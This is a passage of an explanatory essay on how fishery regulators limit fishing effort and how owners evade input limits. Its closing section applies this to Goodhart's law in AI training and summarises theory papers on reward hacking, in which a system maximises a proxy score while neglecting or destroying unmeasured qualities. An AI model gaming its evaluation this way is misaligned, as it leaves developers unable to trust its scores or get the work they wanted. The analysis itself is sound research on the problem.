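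Officials from the Parties to the Nauru Agreement voted unanimously to recommend keeping the Vessel Day Scheme. They had a review in which Toroa Strategy, a New Zealand consultancy, found "no clear benefit" in changing to a catch scheme then or in the near future. According to a summary by the Parties' own organisation (PNA, 2016), the consultancy judged the current catch sustainable and found no evidence that quotas would, in practice, have protected the fish better. It also considered the day scheme simple and robust to enforce, and said that Pacific leaders had endorsed a solution before anyone had clearly identified a problem.

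The countries also had a lot to lose, because their revenue from the fishery had risen from $60 million in 2010 to an estimated $400 million in 2015. The organisation's chief executive, Transform Aqorau, asked, "Why would we replace it with something we don't know?"

The Parties' office commissioned the review (PNA 2016), so it was independent of the scheme's managers only in that outsiders wrote it. A 2014 review by an Icelandic consultancy, which PNA also published, reached a less firm conclusion. It recommended studying the costs and benefits of switching to rights in catch, but not the switch itself, and said that dealing with effort creep was vital for as long as the countries sold days.

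Later evidence supports Toroa on enforcement. WCPFC (2025), the commission that regulates tuna fishing across the region, reports that it can independently verify purse-seine day limits using several data sources, but can't do this for most catch-based limits. Creep under the scheme has also been fairly flat, depending on the stock assessment used. The rules in PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) date from June 2025, so the countries were still selling days that year, by which time leaders had hoped to be moving to catch limits.

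However, Toroa based its conclusion on the current state of the tuna fishery, and a day limit would be less safe for a schooling fish such as skipjack if the stock were in trouble. Squires, Maunder and colleagues also warn that governments that earn their income by selling days benefit from having more boats than the fishery needs, because the boats compete for days and push up the price.

### What a limit on hours costs

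A limit on fishing time can keep the catch at the right level and still leave a fleet with too many boats. Da-Rocha, Prellezo and colleagues (2018), in *Caps on working hours per vessel*, modelled Spain's Mediterranean fleet, where rules limit each boat's fishing hours. They compared it with a fleet that takes the same total catch under a tax, which lets owners choose their hours. The capped fleet was about 14 per cent larger in the long run, and close to 16 per cent larger at one stage while fish stocks were recovering.

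In their model a boat's output is

y = √(z × l),

where z is how productive the boat is and l is the hours its crew work. Take a good boat with z = 4 and a weak one with z = 1. If hours are cheap enough that the good boat works 4 hours and the weak one works 1, they produce 4 and 1, a total of 5. Now cap every boat at 1 hour. The good boat produces only 2, and it takes two more weak boats to bring the total back to 5. The fleet has grown from two boats to four, although its total working time has fallen from 5 hours to 4.

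The real model has thousands of possible boats, wages can change, and each boat pays a fixed cost to stay in business. The cap lowers wages, which helps weak boats survive, and the extra boats add to the industry's fixed costs. Under the tightest cap that Da-Rocha and colleagues tried, the fleet was a third larger than with no cap.

The 14 per cent figure comes from a simulation, and Da-Rocha and colleagues took several of its parameters from earlier work. They also fixed the amount of capital in each boat, so owners in the model can't respond to the cap by fitting a bigger engine. The estimate therefore measures the effect of holding back the best boats but leaves out capital stuffing, the best-documented response in real fleets.

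### Fees, and New Zealand's charge for catch above quota

A fee on each kilogram landed removes the profit that draws boats in. In the earlier notation, entry stops when p × q × B = c. With a fee of t per kilogram it stops when

(p − t) × q × B = c.

If fish sell for $4 and the fee on the catch is $2, the owner keeps half the price, so entry stops while the stock is still twice as large as it would be without the fee. The owner has no reason to race or to prefer one input to another. If the fee is instead on an input such as days, owners will still replace that input with others.

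But a fee doesn't set how much the fleet catches. If the price of fish rises to $5 and the fee stays at $2, the owner keeps $3 instead of $2, and the stock eventually settles a third lower. The regulator has to revise the fee whenever prices or costs change, and still has to observe what each boat lands.

Fishermen also have good reason to oppose fees. When the government gives quotas away, the owners keep the fishery's profit and can sell their shares if they leave. Under a fee, that profit goes to the government. Boyce argues that fishermen would oppose any scheme to sell them quotas or permits, and the same reasoning applies to a fee. The Pacific islands can charge for access partly because many of the boats that pay are foreign.

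New Zealand uses a charge more narrowly, for catch above a fisherman's individual quota. He can buy quota from someone else to cover the extra fish, or land them and pay the government a "deemed value" for each kilogram. The charge is meant to be low enough that fishermen land the extra fish rather than dump them, but high enough that they don't set out to catch them. Squires, Maunder and colleagues describe the principle as letting the fisherman keep no more money than the extra fish cost him.

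Suppose again that fish sell for $5 a kilogram. Landing a fish already in the net costs $1, while finding, catching and landing another would cost $3 in all. A fisherman with no quota left will land the fish in his net if the charge is below

$5 − $1 = $4,

and will go looking for more if it is below

$5 − $3 = $2.

The charge therefore has to be between $2 and $4. It also has to be higher than the cost of renting quota, or owners will pay the charge instead and the total allowable catch will stop limiting them.

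The right range for the charge depends on the price of fish. If the price drops to $3.50, the range becomes $0.50 to $2.50, and a charge of $3 that used to work now encourages dumping. Fishermen who want a lower charge can fairly say that they can't avoid a species that has become plentiful, and that an excessive charge punishes them for landing it honestly. Opponents can fairly reply that a lower charge may make an accidental catch profitable and let the fleet exceed its limit. Either argument can be right, depending on the price and the boat. When fish sell for $5 a kilogram, for example, it would take a charge above $3.50 to deter a boat that catches them for $1.50.

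To settle such a dispute, a regulator needs current prices, the cost of catching the species deliberately, and some evidence of how much fish the crews are dumping. Evidence of dumping is the hardest to get, because dumped fish don't appear in the landing records.

### Conditions that favour each instrument

Input limits suit fisheries where officials can check the input cheaply and boats can't easily replace it with other inputs. They are also useful where the stock is hard to estimate each year, or where boats catch many species together. The regulator has to be willing to cut the allowance as catchability rises. In four Australian rock lobster fisheries, managers moved from tradable traps to catch quotas even though they could still control total effort. According to Squires, Maunder and colleagues, they switched because keeping the catch sustainable had required more and more restrictions,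 which had become inefficient.

A fleet-wide catch limit needs much less record-keeping about individual boats. It works best where officials can count landings quickly and boats have little to gain from speed, for instance because processing plants can take only a limited amount of fish each day. If owners can easily add power or new boats can enter, the limit may still protect the stock, but the season will get shorter.

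Individual quotas work best when scientists can estimate the stock well, one species makes up most of the catch, and fish of different sizes sell for similar prices. It also helps if boats land at a few ports and the fishery earns enough to pay for independent observers to monitor the catch. A mixed fishery with one scarce species, hundreds of landing places and no observers is close to the worst case.

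A fee is most useful where the regulator can revise it quickly and tolerate some variation in the catch. It is easier to introduce where the people who pay it aren't the voters who would have to approve it, or where it applies only to catch above a quota, as in New Zealand.

Regulators often combine these instruments. In Hawaii's swordfish fishery, managers limited both the number of times boats could set their lines and the number of sea turtles the fleet could catch. They later dropped the limit on sets because the turtle limit had made it redundant.

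## Writing, enforcing and revising the limit

A regulator who limits an input must choose a unit to measure it in. Using a single dimension, such as the number of boats or days, makes compliance easy for both regulators and owners to check, but it treats large and small boats alike. The countries that run the Vessel Day Scheme in the Pacific used to license no more than 205 tuna purse seiners, according to IATTC's *Capacity management in the Western and Central Pacific Ocean*, and later switched to limiting fishing days. Counting days alone would still have favoured big boats, so they also weight each day by the length of the boat.

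Under the current rules, which PNA amended in June 2025, a day's fishing by a boat shorter than 50 metres uses half a day of a country's allowance. A boat of 50 to 80 metres uses one day, and a longer boat uses a day and a half. These rates have not changed since PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Purse Seine Fishery* (2005), the first version of the scheme.

The bands are easy to apply but wide. An 80-metre boat has about four times the volume of a 50-metre boat with the same proportions, yet both use one day. An owner has reason to build right up to 80 metres but no further, because a few more centimetres would raise the charge by half. A charge that rose steadily with length would remove the jump, but then every owner would have reason to dispute every centimetre. With bands, an inspector needs to measure carefully only the boats that are close to 50 or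 80 metres long.

Kilowatt-days multiply engine power by days fished. A boat with a 500-kilowatt engine that fishes for 100 days uses 50,000 kilowatt-days. If the owner fits a 1,000-kilowatt engine, the same allowance lasts only 50 days. If the new engine doubles the daily catch, the total catch stays the same, but if it raises the daily catch by only half, the total falls by a quarter. A composite unit therefore sets the rate at which owners can trade one input for the other, and they move towards whichever input catches more fish for the allowance it uses.

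A composite also leaves out some inputs. The Pacific length factors don't account for a boat's width, its fish wells or the drifting devices it uses to find tuna. The PNA rules list well size, vessel capacity and drifting devices among the things the countries may have to control if boats start catching more per day.

### One limit or several

Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery has tried several units for limiting fishing. Jarrett's *Initial Allocation of Unitisation (Boat/Engine Units) as Harvesting Rights* traces its rules from 1977, when the government restricted entry. The criteria were so loose that 292 boats qualified, although only 145 had fished the year before. Owners also transferred licences to larger trawlers.

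In 1984 the government gave every boat a number of capacity units, calculated as

0.212 × length × breadth × depth + engine power,

with dimensions in metres and power in kilowatts. A trawler 20 metres long, 6 wide and 4 deep, with a 300-kilowatt engine, would rate about 402 units. The owner could replace it with any boat that had no more units, or buy extra units from somebody else. Under this formula, one kilowatt of engine power cost as much as 4.7 cubic metres of hull.

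The government then tightened the limits. In 1987 it cut the number of nets allowed per boat from four to two. ABARE, the government's bureau of agricultural economics, reports that effort creep reversed the resulting fall in fishing power within four years. In 1993 the government cancelled part of every owner's capacity units. Jarrett puts the cut at 30.76 per cent, though the total fell from 72,218 units to 53,844, or about 25 per cent. The number of active boats fell from 171 to 124 in a year.

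Owners used bigger nets instead of bigger hulls and engines. The average length of headrope, the rope along the top of a net's mouth, grew through most of the 1990s while capacity units fell. Owners also exploited the formula for calculating units. Jarrett describes "tonnage wells" and lowered accommodation, which let a bigger boat keep the same number of units. Jarrett also describes engine makers who gave the same engine a lower continuous rating. Other owners changed the injectors and fuel settings after installing the engine to raise its power without changing its units. New trawlers had more fishing power than most older ones but considerably fewer units.

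The limits also seem to have made fishing more wasteful. ABARE cites a 2004 study by Kompas and colleagues of technical efficiency, a boat's catch as a share of the most it could have caught with the same inputs. Among boats fishing for banana prawns, average efficiency fell from 75.1 per cent in 1994 to 68.2 per cent in 2000. ABARE reports that fishing power kept rising, so boats were not catching less per day. It attributes the fall in efficiency to an inefficient mix of long nets and restricted hulls and engines. The timing fits this explanation, but the average could also fall if the best boats improved and the rest did not.

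The Australian Government (1999) then replaced the hull and engine units with rights to use a certain length of headrope. This limited the input owners had been substituting, but let them enlarge their hulls and engines again. ABARE predicted that they would do so and that managers would have to keep reducing nets or some other input.

A regulator could try to avoid this by limiting several inputs at once. Chapman and Cao, in *An agent–based bioeconomic model of a fishery with input controls*, tested the idea on a hypothetical fishery, using data on the northern fishery's tiger prawns. The model's six competing operators each try to earn as much as they can, and may respond to a shorter season by investing in their boats.

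| Season | Investment in boats | Fishery's net returns over five years | Stock left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 weeks | Allowed | $46.3 million | 2,874 tonnes |
| 22 weeks | Allowed | $58.6 million | 4,060 tonnes |
| 17 weeks | Allowed | $61.5 million | 4,295 tonnes |
| 22 weeks | Forbidden | $64.4 million | 5,069 tonnes |

A single owner of the fishery would leave about 5,000 tonnes. To match that with a season limit alone, managers would have to cut the season to about 12 weeks. If they also stopped operators from investing in their boats, the season could last 22 weeks. Operators who could not improve their boats fished for more weeks instead, and total fishing days rose by 9 per cent. Chapman and Cao treat the gain of about $6 million as the most that managers should spend on enforcing the limit on investment.

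The real figure is probably lower, because nobody in the model evades the ban on investment and five years is too short for boats to wear out. In the actual fishery, a 1987 government rule made owners give up an extra licence, and often extra capacity units, when they replaced a boat. Jarrett reports that few owners built new boats and that the fleet became old and inefficient.

Each extra limit adds something to measure, and officers in Alaska would have needed a dry dock to check a boat's width. A second limit is most useful on an input that inspectors can check easily and that would otherwise be the easiest substitute. Dupont's advice to favour inputs with few substitutes applies to the whole set of limited inputs.

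### Why the prawn fishery kept its effort limits

ABARE thought effort creep was inevitable under any input limit and wanted individual catch quotas instead. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA), which runs the fishery, considered quotas for years and, according to the trade magazine World Fishing, planned to make its final decision in June 2012. It eventually kept the effort limits, and added a minimum catch rate for the main species and a way to adjust total effort each year. World Fishing reported that AFMA based the decision on scientific and economic analysis and a detailed risk assessment of the options.

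One argument against quotas was that the number of prawns varies enormously from year to year. Jarrett puts the long-run sustainable catch of banana prawns at about 4,000 tonnes a year, but after the heavy monsoon of 1974 boats caught more than 12,500 tonnes. A quota fixed before the season could be far too high or far too low. ABARE replied that a manager needs much the same information to set the number of fishing days. That is true, but in a poor season too many days do less harm than too large a quota, because boats catch less per day when there are fewer prawns.

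### Certificates and continuous measurement

A day at sea is easy to measure automatically. Boats in the Vessel Day Scheme must transmit their position at least once an hour, compared with every four hours under the 2005 rules. If the transmitter fails, the crew must report by hand every four hours. A boat that can't comply must stow its gear and go to port, so the owner loses fishing time if the equipment stays broken.

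Engine power is harder to measure, and European inspectors have found many boats with more power than their certificates state. Under EU law, a country may certify an engine only if it can't deliver more than the stated maximum. To make certificates more reliable, the European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025) recommends that officials first check that the engine isn't far too powerful for the boat. It then recommends testing the engine before installation, sealing or electronically locking its settings, and running a sea trial.

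After certification, officials choose boats to check according to risk, for example by comparing engine power with tonnage. They compare each boat's documents with its tracking data and logbooks, and measure the engine if the records look wrong. The Commission defines engine power as power at the engine's output, but inspectors often measure it at the propeller shaft, after the gearbox has absorbed some of it. If the gearbox loses 4 per cent, a shaft reading of 480 kilowatts means the engine is producing 500. Inspectors who don't correct for this will pass some boats that are over the limit.

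A test shows only what the engine did that day. From 2028, EU law will require some boats to have their engines monitored continuously by a device that stores its readings on board. The European Commission's *Technical specifications and guidance for the implementation of devices* (2025) explains which boats need one. Boats with a certified power above 221 kilowatts that tow their gear must carry the device if a joint assessment by EU countries finds a high risk of cheating. Boats of 120 to 221 kilowatts must carry it, whatever the risk, if they use bottom trawls or Danish seines (nets hauled in by long ropes) in the Plaice Box, a protected area of the North Sea.

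The 221-kilowatt threshold refers to the power on the certificate, which may be false. A trawler with a 500-kilowatt engine and a certificate for 220 would escape the first requirement. But countries may also require devices on less powerful boats that tow gear, and if a boat's records suggest excess power, they must either measure the engine or have a device fitted.

Both guidance documents are non-binding, although a majority of member states in the Commission's expert group endorsed them in March 2025. Continuous measurement costs more per boat than a certificate, and owners may tamper with the device. But continuous measurement makes it much harder to pass a test and then turn the engine up again.

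### When inspectors should visit

Even with measuring devices, somebody has to inspect the devices and everything they don't measure. The economists Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tested how often and how predictably inspectors should visit. They describe the experiment in a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

Every September, when hake reproduce, Chile bans people from catching or selling them. Although this is not an input limit, inspectors face the same problem of finding breaches that people are trying to hide. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomly assigned visits by government agents who could penalise vendors, a campaign asking consumers not to buy hake, both, or neither. They also randomly varied how often the agents came and whether vendors could predict the visits. Trained surveyors posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

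The surveyors' attempts to buy hake mattered because vendors adapted. Many took the hake off display but sold it to customers who asked. Others kept it on ice and claimed it had been caught in August, before the ban. Even so, hake sales fell twice as much in areas with inspections as in areas with neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. The campaign reduced sales almost as much as inspections did.

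Predictable visits had relatively little effect, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a vendor earns g from a day of illegal sales and pays a fine f if an inspector catches him. If inspectors come on a random day each week, selling every day exposes him to an average fine of f/7 a day, so he will stop if

f > 7g.

If inspectors always come on Tuesday, a seller can avoid the fine, however large it is, by making no illegal sales that day. He loses one seventh of those sales.

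More frequent visits backfired because they taught vendors the inspectors' routine faster. A vendor who needs four visits to learn what the inspectors look for would take most of September to learn it from weekly visits. Three visits a week would teach him in less than ten days, and he could hide fish for the rest of the month. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that frequent visits led vendors to hide and freeze more hake, while infrequent, unpredictable visits reduced sales substantially even after allowing for hidden fish.

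The finding about predictability probably applies to boats too, since some Dutch crews appear to have used illegal nets when they knew the patrol ship was away. The finding about frequency may apply less readily, because a vendor in the experiment could see several inspections in a month, whereas the Dutch patrol boards only one or two boats a day in a fleet of more than a hundred. A regulator whose inspectors rarely board the same boat has less reason to worry that crews will learn from extra visits how to hide a breach.

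### Revising the limit

Offsetting effort creep means repeatedly cutting the owners' allowance. But owners buy boats that last for decades and want to know how much fishing they will be able to do. The 1993 cut in the prawn fishery was hard on them because a boat without enough capacity units could not fish at all. Jarrett says such compulsory cuts cause severe financial hardship and often end in court.

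The fishery's gear rights make smaller and more frequent cuts possible. The *Northern Prawn Fishery Management Amendment Plan 2001 (No. NPF 03)* (Australian Government, 2001) lets officials set a total length of headrope for the fleet, which is divided among the rights. By lowering the total, they can cut every owner's share by the same proportion without redefining the right. In December 2021 the Australian Government (2021) set the total for boats towing two nets at 3,193.11 metres, or 9 centimetres per right, so an owner with 400 rights could use 36 metres of headrope. If officials cut the total by 10 per cent, the same rights would cover 32.4 metres, and the owner could fit smaller nets or buy more rights.

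Officials can also shorten the season. AFMA's *Oct 2025 NORMAC Minutes* (2025) record that the fishery's 2024 harvest strategy permits either method, and that AFMA's commission had asked its advisers to consider shortening nets instead of the season. Owners have a reason to tow a shorter net faster with a bigger engine, or to catch more each day by any means if the season is shorter.

Owners may value a timely decision even when they disagree about what it should be. AFMA reports that the prawn industry could not agree on future arrangements after several years of poor economic conditions, but that operators unanimously wanted the commission to decide before the next season. The commission kept the limit at 4,014 boat days for the 2025 tiger prawn season, according to AFMA's *NPRAG November25 Minutes* (2026).

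A regulator can give owners more certainty by publishing a schedule of cuts in advance. Suppose it announces ten years of cuts to offset creep of 2 per cent a year. If creep turns out to be 3.5 per cent, effective effort will still grow by 16 per cent. If there is no creep, the fleet will lose 18 per cent of its days unnecessarily. Basing each year's cut on the latest measurement would reduce these errors, but owners could not plan ahead and would have a reason to hide new equipment. A published schedule with a correction every five years is a reasonable compromise. If creep runs 2 percentage points a year above the forecast, effective effort will rise by about 10 per cent before the correction.

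Under the Vessel Day Scheme, the chief executive must brief the participating countries every year on any effort creep since the scheme began, and they must take whatever action is necessary to stop it harming the fishery. The rules do not specify how large a cut in fishing days should follow from a given amount of creep, so the governments have to negotiate it. A cut could affect much of their income. FAO's *Adaptive management of fisheries in response to climate change* (2021) reports that in 2016 fishing access fees provided between 28 and 98 per cent of government revenue in six of the nine participating countries and territories. But a cut might also raise the price of each day, so it would not necessarily reduce their income.

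The penalty for exceeding the limit, by contrast, is automatic. A country that goes over its allowance by fewer than 100 days loses the same number the following year. If it goes over by 100 days or more, it loses 120 per cent of the excess. A small overrun therefore only uses next year's days early, but going from 99 days over to 100 raises the deduction from 99 days to 120.

### Clauses against avoidance

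Regulators can't foresee every way round a limit. A general anti-avoidance clause tries to cover the ones they missed by forbidding arrangements that defeat the purpose of a rule, even if they comply with its wording. The best-known examples are in tax law. Since 2013, the United Kingdom's tax authority has been able to cancel the benefit of a tax arrangement that it can show is abusive.

In a fishery, such a clause would easily cover a crew who leave their nets fishing while the boat is in port. It might also have covered the prawn trawlers' tonnage wells, if their only purpose was to reduce the number of capacity units. An unusually wide boat is a harder case, because the owner can say that it is safer and that he also needs it for another fishery, and both may be true.

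The clause reduces legal certainty. Somebody ordering a new boat needs to know before construction starts whether it will be legal. If an official can decide afterwards that the design defeats the purpose of the rule, owners may put off useful improvements and banks may be less willing to lend. Officials could also apply the clause to some owners and not others. A regulator can reduce these problems by ruling on designs in advance and by applying new interpretations only to boats not yet ordered.

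A broad definition with narrow exceptions gives some of the same protection with less uncertainty. Under the Vessel Day Scheme, fishing includes any activity that "can reasonably be expected to result in" locating or catching fish. A day in a country's waters outside port normally counts as a fishing day, and an operator who wants to reclaim it must submit the boat's electronic log and apply by the 15th of the next month. Doubtful cases therefore count against the allowance unless the operator shows otherwise. The 2005 rules also treated a boat as fishing whenever its gear was not completely stowed. An inspector can see whether a net is stowed, but proving what the skipper intended to do with it is much harder.

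Neither broad definitions nor anti-avoidance clauses work well against input substitution. A tuna boat with larger fish wells still uses one day for each day it fishes, however broadly the rules define fishing. An anti-avoidance clause strict enough to forbid larger wells would also forbid many ordinary improvements to boats. It is usually better to let owners make the improvement and reduce the number of fishing days allowed to offset it.

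## What theories of Goodhart's law say about more capable agents

A boat owner under a limit on fishing days has no interest in the number of days as such. He wants to earn money, and the limit restricts how he can do it. Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the system so that it earns a higher score, use their proxy as the objective. If M is the quantity that the regulator or developer measures, the two problems are:

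- in a fishery, maximise the owner's profit while keeping M at or below the limit
- in AI training, maximise M

In both cases the person who chose M cares about something else, which theorists write as G, for goal.

A limit has no effect until the agent reaches it. Some European fleets were allowed more fishing days than they wanted, so they had no reason to get round the limit. Even an owner who has reached the limit stops buying gear when the next unit would cost more than it earns. AI training, by contrast, keeps favouring whatever raises the score until the developers end it.

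In both problems, whatever M leaves out changes because nobody is measuring it. If a rule counts boats but not engines, owners buy bigger engines, so the omitted input grows. If a score counts the tests a program passes but not how readable the code is, training favours code that passes more tests at the expense of readability, so the omitted quality declines.

A trained system may not pursue even the proxy exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a model can represent only some functions, learns from limited data, and stops training before it reaches the best solution. A model trained to recognise insects in ordinary photographs may fail on an unusual background because it learned to associate insects with foliage. In the mathematical models of Goodhart's law discussed here, by contrast, the agent does maximise its score.

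### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) considers a regulator who can't observe the goal, G, and so permits only states of the world where a metric, M, passes a threshold. It distinguishes four ways the link between M and G can then break down. The paper doesn't discuss fishing, but each of the four has a counterpart there.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. Take the EU's exemption for groups of boats that caught little cod. If officials estimate the share of cod from a sample of trips, some groups will qualify by luck. When goal and error are both normally distributed around zero and independent,

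expected G = M × variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of the error).

If true quality and measurement error have equal variances, a group that looks two points better than average is probably only one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. Discounting the score corrects the forecast, but the regulator still can't tell which groups were lucky.

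In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Suppose a regulator estimates how much fishing mortality falls when a boat leaves crowded grounds, then removes most of the fleet. The remaining boats no longer tangle each other's gear, so each catches more than the earlier figures implied. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than random error because a system's behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as it is scaled up.

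Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. When the Canadian government bought out licensed salmon boats that didn't fish for salmon, it reduced the number of licensed boats without reducing salmon fishing.

In adversarial Goodhart, a measure stops tracking its goal because another agent with different goals responds to the measure. One example is a mechanic who lowers an engine's power for its certificate and raises it again afterwards.

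Input substitution also belongs under the adversarial heading. It works through what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. Fishing mortality depends on both the number of boats and their gear, but the regulator treats gear as fixed. Their closest model is the "cobra effect", in which the regulator rewards the agent for raising M, and the agent raises it by changing something the regulator had ignored. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

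This account fits fishing rules poorly in one respect. A cobra breeder changes a cause that the rule ignores in order to increase the measure, whereas a boat owner keeps the measure at the legal limit and changes an ignored cause of the goal. The owner gains nothing from a better score and may even want the fish stock to recover.

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. The objection is strong in fisheries, because the category covers both building a wide boat and forging an engine certificate, and regulators need different remedies for the two.

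### What happens to an omitted attribute

An AI system whose objective leaves out just one thing people value can eventually make them worse off than if it had done nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this under certain conditions. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so the system eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Its objective counts only some of the attributes, and it pursues that objective as far as is physically possible.

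One of their examples is a website that ranks posts for its users. In a simplified version, people value advertising revenue a and community well-being b equally, so total value is a + b. The available resources require that

b ≤ 10 − a²/10.

The system starts with no revenue and is scored only on revenue.

| Revenue | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
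| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The first five units of revenue lower well-being by 2.5 units, which is a good exchange. The next five lower it by 7.5, and the exchange keeps getting worse. But the system can still raise the score as long as well-being can fall further, so it drives well-being to its minimum.

The result depends on two conditions. First, trade-offs must eventually become bad enough that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. If each extra unit of revenue always reduced well-being by half a unit, total value would keep rising. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If well-being couldn't drop below 5, the system would stop at about 7.1 units of revenue and a total value of 12.1, which is higher than at the start.

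Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to avoid the loss. One is for the designer to require the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. In the example, the system would then achieve nothing, because the starting point already uses all the resources. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

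Alternatively, the designer can keep revising the score so that it counts whichever attributes are worth most for the resources they use. In the example that means rewarding revenue up to 5 units and then stopping. This works only if the designer can still change the score, the system changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and the system sacrifices well-being only when that increases revenue.

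Canadian officials revised their limit on salmon boats, but too slowly to stop owners from building much bigger ones. But a fishery doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions, because owners pursue profit and stop adding gear when it no longer pays.

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published a summary of its reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The summary is positive overall but includes concerns about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and how transparent the conditions are.

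Economists had studied a similar problem among employees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask principal-agent model shows that people with several tasks shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. In this version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and evaluation covers only some of them.

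Suppose a system writes reports and divides 100 units of effort between polish (e₁), which the developer measures, and accuracy (e₂), which the developer doesn't. A report's value is √e₁ + √e₂, so the best split is 50 each, which gives a value of 14.1. Suppose now that half of the system's behaviour follows the evaluation and half follows what the developer really wants. Polish keeps its full weight, but accuracy gets half. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so it divides 80 to 20 and the value falls to 13.4.

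This loss is much milder than the one on the website. Accuracy gets less effort than it should, but effort can't go below zero and the system still gives accuracy some weight. Which model fits a real case depends on whether the system merely neglects the unmeasured quality or can gain by destroying it.

Wang and Huang add that developers can often calculate how a reward model weights each quality, and so predict the distortion before deployment. Measured qualities can be distorted too. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than the developer values them, the system will put too much effort into pleasing people.

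### When the measure is sometimes very wrong

How much harm comes from selecting strictly on an imperfect measure also depends on how often the measure is far out. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is the gap between the measure and the goal. They ask what happens to G if someone keeps only the options with the highest M. In most of their results the gap is independent of the goal, and the answer depends on its tail, meaning how likely very large gaps are.

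If the gaps between score and true value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gap above 6 is more than a million times rarer than one above 3. Under one of the power laws studied, doubling the gap makes it only about six times rarer, so the highest scores come mostly from large errors rather than good options.

| Goal | Gap | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
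|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising, though its correlation with the measure slowly fades among top scores |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its average without any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal | Keeps rising, and the measure remains an excellent guide |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when stricter selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. The third row is a strong case, but its end result is only as bad as choosing at random. Harm can be unlimited only if the size of the gap depends on the goal. If the worst options have the most erratic scores, the highest-scoring options can be the worst ones.

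A rough limit has been suggested for how strictly to select when the gap between the measure and the goal is thick-tailed. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimated how easily it would change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. They say that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

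The problem could arise in a fishery through engine certificates. Suppose a regulator gives extra fishing days to the boats with the least certified power for their size. Some boats appear to have several times their certified power, so the more strictly the regulator selects, the larger the share of selected boats that will probably have false certificates. The gap between certified and actual power also depends on actual power, which the regulator wants to limit, because an owner needs a powerful engine to have much power to hide.

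Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied cases where the goal and the gap depend on each other. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the gap, stricter selection still raises the goal without limit, which they call the benign form of Goodhart's law. In another example, the gap follows a power law and tends to be large when the goal is small, so selection drives the goal towards zero, its minimum. The goal falls faster when the gap has a thinner tail, so a thinner tail isn't always safer.

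The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) reserve "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum, so the power-law case in the table, where the goal falls only to its average, is weak in their paper but strong in the 2024 one.

Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They want a limit on how far anyone optimises such systems, because developers can't locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish that default, though the uncertainty is a reason for caution. Majka and El-Mhamdi say researchers still need to study how common heavy tails are in real applications.

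### Whether capability makes gaming worse

Manheim and Garrabrant say the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they are especially critical for AI. It is less clear whether a more capable system produces worse results, partly because "capability" means different things in different models.

In Wang and Huang's model, capability is the amount of effort available. If the report-writing system has 200 units instead of 100, it puts 160 into polish and 40 into accuracy. The report's value rises from 13.4 to 19.0, while the best possible value rises from 14.1 to 20. The shortfall grows from 0.7 to 1.0, but the developer still gets a better and more accurate report.

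Adding tools to a system has a different effect. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds an aspect of quality to evaluate, as do many pairs of tools, because the system can combine them badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 aspects and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Developers who can evaluate five aspects per tool would cover at most 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. Coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

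In Wang and Huang's model, one overall score is enough if it weighs every quality as the developer would. For example, a score equal to √e₁ + √e₂ would lead the report-writing system to the best split. Wang and Huang argue against relying on one score because a single number provides only one dimension of feedback, but counting dimensions doesn't show whether a score depends on the right things. Building a score that does may still be very hard.

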